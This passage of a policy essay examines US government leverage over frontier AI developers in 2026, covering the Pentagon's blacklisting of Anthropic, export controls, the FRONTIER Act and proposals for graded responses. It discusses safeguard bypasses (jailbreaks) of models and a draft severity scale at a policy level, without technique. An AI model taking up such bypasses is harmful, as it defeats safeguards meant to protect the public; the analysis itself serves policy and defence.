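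The examples behind this reasoning look weak in Lin's account. One involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The overseas dispute began when an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software supplier, questioned the use of Claude, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company did not object to that use. The general worry is still reasonable, because a developer that shapes a model's values can shape the next version differently, and a buyer may not find every change by testing.

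The courts also disagreed about motive. The majority in Washington, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept expanding its business with the company. On this view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions had also been in place for years, and that nobody at the Pentagon called the company a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

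The majority better explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, since the demand for "all lawful uses" was new. But a contract dispute does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop military suppliers from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin held that Hegseth had no power to do that, and the 2018 law covers only work done for the government. Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenting judge in Washington, thought the law did not authorise the action against Anthropic at all.

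Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Contractors may go further than the law requires. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers are advising them to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely.

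### What the government can compel

The blacklisting punished Anthropic but did not give the Pentagon what it had asked for. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, comes closer to taking a product by force. Its best-known power lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before any others. The government routinely uses such orders for military equipment.

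An order for Claude would raise harder questions. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could say that it does not sell Claude without the two prohibitions. The Pentagon could reply that the prohibitions are only contract terms and that the product is the same without them. That reply has some force, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those terms on the Pentagon's version.

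The reply fails if the Pentagon wants Anthropic to train out Claude's own refusals, because that would mean making a new product. No court has decided whether the Defense Production Act can compel a company to do that. The Act also expressly excludes employment contracts, so the government could use it to place an order with Anthropic but not to stop its engineers from resigning.

Hegseth's threats were less contradictory than Lin suggests. She objected that the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security while the label treated it as a danger, but a supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable. It is harder to explain why officials kept seeking a contract, and access to Anthropic's Mythos model, if they feared sabotage.

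The government can also influence a company without a direct order. The export controls of June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw two models. In 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A government can negotiate for similar rights in an AI company. The owners have to agree, though they may have little choice if they need government licences or contracts.

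Outright nationalisation would almost certainly need an act of Congress. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 to prevent a wartime strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation. Based on Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, compensation for that company alone might have been around $1.75 trillion in November 2026, more than the United States spends on defence in a year.

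| Lever | Main legal limit | Use against frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Companies can reject some orders, and nobody has tested it on changes to a model | Biden used it from 2023 to demand safety information, under an order Trump later revoked; Hegseth threatened to use it to compel supply |
| Procurement exclusion | The government must follow set procedures and cannot punish speech | Used against Anthropic, with conflicting rulings |
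| Export licences | The law covers exports and releases to foreigners, and may not cover mere use of a model | Used against Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Equity stakes | The owners have to agree | Discussed; the government is not known to hold one |
| Nationalisation | Congress has to authorise it and the state has to pay | Only discussed |

### Soft nationalisation

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the US government would probably gain control of AI companies gradually, through a mix of regulation, security requirements, contracts and oversight, rather than take them over outright. Private investors would keep their shares. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project, made a few months earlier, implied a more sudden change.

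By December 2026, events had matched the gradual version more closely. Investors still owned the companies, but officials had used export law and nominally voluntary arrangements to gain a say in when new models came out and who could use them.

But the thesis is easy to confirm, because almost any rule counts as a partial lever. A stricter test is whether the government could make a company do something it was determined not to do. In February officials could not make Anthropic accept autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, even by threatening billions of dollars of its revenue, though in June they forced it to withdraw Fable 5. So far the levers have worked much better for stopping a company from selling a model than for making it supply one on the government's terms.

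Different parts of the government also treated Anthropic differently. While the Pentagon was blacklisting the company, its own National Security Agency was using Mythos. In early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", and the next day Michael insisted it was still a supply chain risk, according to Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. A company that faces several agencies with separate powers and different demands has lost some independence, but nobody has gained an owner's control over it.

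### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive as they can a president, and a commander cannot have a supplier reconsidering its terms during an operation. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had offered to grant exceptions to their prohibitions in real time if the Pentagon called them. If so, the offer was poor, because an officer under attack has little time to wait for a company's approval.

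Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defends the Pentagon in more measured terms. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects when a supplier that the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". His argument supports replacing Anthropic but gives little support to forcing it to sell.

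Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered several times to help it move to another supplier. The dispute was therefore more about whether a seller can attach conditions to what it sells than about who commands the army. Companies often attach such conditions, but frontier AI is unusual because only a handful of companies make it. If they all imposed the same condition, they could in effect set policy for the armed forces. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that they were not all imposing the same condition in 2026.

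The appeal to elected government is also weaker where the legislature has not acted. "All lawful uses" leaves the choice to the executive wherever Congress has passed no law, and Anthropic argued that surveillance law has this kind of gap. Congress could settle the matter by permitting or forbidding such uses, and its decision would have more democratic authority than a company's terms or a defence secretary's deadline.

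Opponents of compulsion also warn that it would remove a check on power. Mass surveillance has usually required the cooperation of many people, some of whom may object or resign. If a model does the work and the government can overrule its developer, far fewer people can refuse. Compulsion also creates a safety problem, because a developer that has tested a model for some uses cannot vouch for it in others. The Pentagon tests models itself before using them, but that may not be enough if the technology is unreliable.

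The outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit case show how widely these concerns are shared. The opinion lists fifteen supporting Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters include the American Civil Liberties Union, technology trade associations, 149 former judges, retired senior officers, a former defence secretary, Catholic theologians, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. The number of briefs is weak evidence of who is right in law, and most of these groups opposed the blacklisting without necessarily endorsing Anthropic's two prohibitions.

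Employees' opinions matter because frontier developers depend on a small number of people who can easily find other jobs. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. In the California case, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Anthropic never gave in, so it is not known how many of its staff would have left if it had.

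### Did the pressure work?

The Pentagon failed to get Claude for all lawful uses, but it found other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time of the blacklisting. In September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying that military users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, far faster than both.

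Michael had a strong incentive to call the change a success. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in twenty minutes what took four hours on government systems, but the official was mostly complaining that those systems did not allow building agents or connecting AI to an inbox. Neither remark is good evidence about which model is better for military work.

If the replacements are as good as Michael says, the Pentagon could have switched to them without blacklisting anyone. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic. Buying from several developers reduces any one company's power to dictate terms and avoids the legal problems of compulsion. The threats may have made other companies more willing to agree, but no public evidence shows that they did.

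The pressure drove away some of Anthropic's customers, but Anthropic is still an American company and still works with other parts of the government. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the label. The company told the court that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients if the full set of measures took effect. In its request for a rehearing, it argues that the September ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

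Anthropic gave government agencies access to Mythos, its most valuable model for national security at the time, without being ordered to. It briefed officials before sharing the model outside the company and offered national security customers free help. It may have been hoping to repair relations, so the earlier threats could have played some part. But a compulsory order in February would have covered only the Claude models available that month, which Mythos surpassed within weeks. A seized model does not improve after delivery, so the government would still need the people who can build the next one.

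## What would proportionate control of access look like?

Officials had to stretch their powers to issue the June export order and to blacklist Anthropic. To restrict a dangerous model without stretching the law, a government needs a test for when restriction is justified, and procedures already in place before the danger appears.

### When is an emergency measure justified?

In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Rita Floyd draws on just war theory, which concerns when a state may fight and how it should stop, to work out when securitisation is right. She argues that it is just only if there is a real existential threat to something that deserves protection, and if those in charge sincerely intend to protect it. They must expect to do more good than harm, and have a reasonable chance of success, and a better one than less drastic measures would offer. They must also end the exceptional measures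 once the threat has passed.

Floyd was writing about security in general, but an official could turn each criterion into a question before restricting a model.

| Criterion | Question for the official | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Real threat | What can people do with this model that they cannot do with others on sale, and who has tested it? | By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's examples added nothing new; officials published no others |
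| Right intention | Would we do the same to a company we got on with? | Unclear, since officials already distrusted Anthropic |
| Proportionality | Who will lose access, and what do they use the model for? | No public sign that anyone counted |
| Chance of success | Would a narrower step work nearly as well? | Anthropic could probably have fixed the bypass with the model online |
| Ending | What would make us lift this, and when will we look again? | Lifted after 18 days, but Commerce can bring it back |

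Hardly any decision about access would meet the first criterion as Floyd means it. A model that helps someone break into a company's network, for example, does not threaten a society's survival. Officials can still act, but they should normally use ordinary law, with notice, reasons and a right of appeal, and keep emergency powers for much worse cases. The official who wants the restriction is also the one answering the questions, so a workable scheme has to let somebody else check the answers.

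### Published thresholds, notice and appeal

In RUSI's view, tiered access needs to be accountable, which means settling who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. The EU's AI Act settles similar matters for government oversight of models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no such risk.

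The Commission can demand documents under Article 91, and its AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92 if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. European officials can therefore seek to take a model off the market, as American officials did in June, but the developer would know the grounds and have a chance to respond.

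Rules like these make releases more predictable for developers and customers, whereas the American executive order relies on a classified threshold. But a published number goes out of date. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, argues in *What Should Be Done* that better training methods soon undermine any threshold based on a model's characteristics, and that developers may one day update a model's weights every hour. Ball would regulate the company instead. That suits safety audits, but access decisions concern particular models, so somebody still has to decide which models the controls cover. Tests of what a model can do would be a better trigger than a count of operations, though officials would need to keep some test questions secret so that developers could not train for them.

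A published power can still have unclear terms. RUSI points out that the EU's code of practice does not define the "appropriate access" that developers should give independent evaluators.

### How bad is a bypass?

An official who hears about a jailbreak needs to know quickly how serious it is. Anthropic and other companies are drafting a scale that scores each jailbreak on four criteria: capability gain beyond existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability.

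Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would probably score low on capability gain, because weaker models produced the same results. Its breadth also looks limited, since the examples all involved finding or demonstrating software flaws. Turning the answers into working test scripts took several manual steps, which suggests a low score for weaponisation. Discoverability is harder to judge, because a skilled team found the technique within days of launch, but an ordinary criminal might not have.

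A shared scale for rating jailbreaks would make it harder for officials to treat every jailbreak as a catastrophe and for companies to call every one minor. But companies are drafting the scale, and a low score could spare them a shutdown. Anthropic promises to start work immediately on fixing the most severe jailbreaks, such as any that attackers are already using against power grids. It has not explained how to combine the scale's four scores or what score should lead a government to act.

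The score for capability gain also measures a jailbreak's danger relative to whatever else is available. That is the right comparison for deciding whether a restriction would help, but as open-weight models improve, the same jailbreak will score lower even though nobody is safer.

### Keeping defenders and allies connected

A restriction does less damage if the people who protect hospitals and power grids can keep using the model. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to encourage developers to set up schemes that preserve access for national cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries, even when everyone else loses it. The developer would vet these users in advance and give them separate accounts, so that an order could exempt them from the start. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department took two weeks to produce a list of approved organisations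 for Mythos 5.

Defenders who are not on the list need to benefit too. Rosen and Covino propose making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a central point for information about AI risks, with channels for passing warnings to other agencies and to industry. A small water company could then learn about a flaw without having access to the model that found it.

Each organisation given access is another place where someone might steal a password or work as a spy. Giving access to fewer organisations is safer but leaves out more of the people who need help. A developer and a government can also disagree about whom to trust, as they did over a South Korean telecommunications company in Project Glasswing. Published criteria for joining would at least let a rejected organisation find out what to change and apply again.

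Foreign defenders also depend on the US government not to interfere with the arrangement. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments negotiate standing assurances like those for energy and defence supplies. These would include advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. The United States already has security of supply arrangements with many allies, in which each side agrees to help the other get priority for urgent defence orders.

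Those arrangements are not legally binding, and a government that thinks its survival is at stake may break even a binding promise. Allies can discourage this by linking AI access to things the United States needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines. Consultation is a more modest but probably more realistic goal. Even a day's notice would let a foreign ministry move its work to a fallback model.

### Who checks the model?

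Independent evaluators can give officials and the public a second opinion, but they also need access, and developers worry about what evaluators might leak. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to make that access easier to negotiate in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Their RUSI project drew on 39 experts, including some from frontier developers.

The framework distinguishes six types of access, which range from sending a model questions to examining its internals, training data and computing systems. For each type, it rates the severity of seven risks, such as theft of the model, stolen login details, and access that continues after the work has ended. These ratings help developers and evaluators choose precautions and decide who is responsible for them. Evaluators would get only the access they need, for a limited time. A developer worried about theft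 could then agree to specific precautions instead of refusing access altogether.

Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative. The framework covers only closed models and excludes access by government regulators, which developers are especially reluctant to grant.

Independent testing can also limit the power of security agencies. Leicht argues that if private evaluators become better than the NSA at testing models, intelligence agencies can no longer claim that only they have the expertise to decide. Ball wants the government to license several private auditors, which could pay specialists more and buy computing power faster than a government agency can.

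Ball concedes that such auditors would at first mostly check whether a company follows its own safety rules, because nobody yet knows how to write excellent ones. An auditor that depends on a few large companies for its income may also hesitate to fail one of them. Licences that the government can revoke would help prevent this, provided officials do not revoke them to punish auditors for findings they dislike.

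### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American attempt to turn these ideas into law is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require large developers to publish their safety rules and have them audited every year. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed independent verifier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

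The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or help making a weapon.

| Stage | What the bill requires | Time limit |
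|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | A preliminary judgement that the risk is imminent, with notice and a chance to fix the problem unless it is too urgent | Lapses after 45 days at most |
| Hearing | The Secretary must share the evidence and justify the order | The developer applies within 10 days and gets a decision within 30 |
| Final order | A written finding that sets out the facts and reasons | Lapses after 90 days; each renewal needs a new finding |
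| Court review | A federal court in Washington can overturn a final order | The court must set a schedule within 10 days |

Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. These rules would have fixed much of what was wrong with the June order, which gave Anthropic no details of the suspected flaw and no formal hearing.

But the bill would not prevent another order like it. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it, so an 18-day shutdown could end before a judge considered it. Only the developer could ask for a hearing, not a hospital that had lost access to the model. An order could also apply to "categories of persons", which could allow a ban on foreigners.

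The bill bars federal officials, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might avoid this rule by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter in June, for example, cited foreign military intelligence, which officials could call an ordinary export control matter. A court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

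Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising so far, partly because it licenses verifiers and does not set detailed technical standards in law. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that its sponsors introduced it on 23 July and that it went to two House committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by mid-September. There is no sign of a vote on the FRONTIER Act since then. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce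 it.

### What the White House Accord leaves open

According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president made clear at the administration's launch of the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 that it prefers agreements with companies to regulation. President Trump signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is not binding and at first had no dates.

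On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of its goals. By the end of the month, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

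All four deadlines concern how companies manage safety internally. They do not settle who may use a model, how an organisation becomes a trusted partner, or whether a customer or an allied government gets any warning before losing access. The effect of the audits will also depend on what the auditors can see and whether anyone outside the company reads their findings. A good audit could give nervous officials a reason to allow a release, but without published rules it could also become another informal condition for release.

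The task force may struggle to settle these matters because it has to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Only weeks before the accord, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department had publicly disagreed about whether to trust Anthropic.

### One bypass, two responses

Suppose a company releases a new model to the public. Three days later, researchers get past some of its safeguards and obtain working attack code for one software flaw. The government could ban all foreigners from using the model, or it could respond in steps:

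1. In the first hours, the developer sends all security-related requests to a weaker model. Government testers and the developer try to repeat the researchers' results, both on the new model and on others already on sale.
2. Within a day or two, they score the bypass. If it adds little to what people can already do, the developer repairs it while the service continues.
3. If it unlocks something seriously dangerous but narrow, the developer blocks that kind of work for everyone except vetted defenders.
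4. If it unlocks many dangerous abilities and is easy to use, the developer withdraws the model from everyone, citizens included. If the developer refuses, the government orders it to, with written reasons and an expiry date.

| | Ban on foreign users | Graded response |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours; Anthropic shut Fable 5 down within five | Hours for the first step if the developer has prepared it, days for a full assessment |
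| Reach | All foreigners, however harmless, and no citizens unless the whole service closes | Anyone who makes a dangerous request |
| Evidence needed | A report of a bypass may be enough | More evidence for each stricter step |
| Harm to users | Most or all lose the model without warning | Most lose only help with security work, unless the danger proves severe |

Whether a shutdown is justified depends on which alternatives officials compare it with. Suppose that shutting the model down costs its users 100 a day and prevents 90 per cent of the expected harm from the bypass, while sending security requests to a weaker model costs them 5 a day and prevents 70 per cent. If the expected daily harm is *D*, a shutdown is better than doing nothing when 0.9*D* is more than 100, which means *D* is above about 111. It is better than the milder step only when 0.9*D* − 100 is more than 0.7*D* − 5, which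 means *D* is above 475.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure *D* precisely. But an official who compares a shutdown only with doing nothing will order one much too readily. In this example, the official would order it at less than a quarter of the danger that would justify it. Floyd's requirement to consider less drastic measures guards against this mistake.

### Too slow, or bound to grow?

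A security hawk would object that a graded response gives attackers too much time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of about 15 hours to take over AISI's hardest simulated network, so an attacker with such a model might finish before the testers had scored the bypass. People also get around graded schemes by stealing passwords, lying about who they are and copying models by distillation.

The objection about speed is a good reason to take the first step before the assessment is complete, and to allow emergency orders without notice. It does not support a nationality ban, which a foreign spy can get around anyway by working through an American accomplice. The hawk has a much stronger case on open-weight models, because any restriction has to come before publication.

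A libertarian would worry more about official control growing than about leaks. If officials keep some power after each retreat, as Leicht expects, companies might eventually need permission to host a model, release it or send its weights abroad. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection, because officials could raise its thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them. But they could renew a final order indefinitely, provided they made a new finding every 90 days.

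Rejecting every scheme would not stop official power from growing, because it grew in 2026 without a statute. Leicht warns that laws passed in a hurry after a shock often give the executive more power, as the PATRIOT Act did after the September 11 attacks. Ball adds that most of the cryptocurrency industry, including many committed libertarians, came to prefer clear rules after unpredictable enforcement. A libertarian could reply that established companies often like rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

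Congress could give any new powers over AI an expiry date, so that they end unless it votes to keep them. This would make it harder for the powers to grow, but not impossible. Congress set some of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but kept renewing them until 2020.
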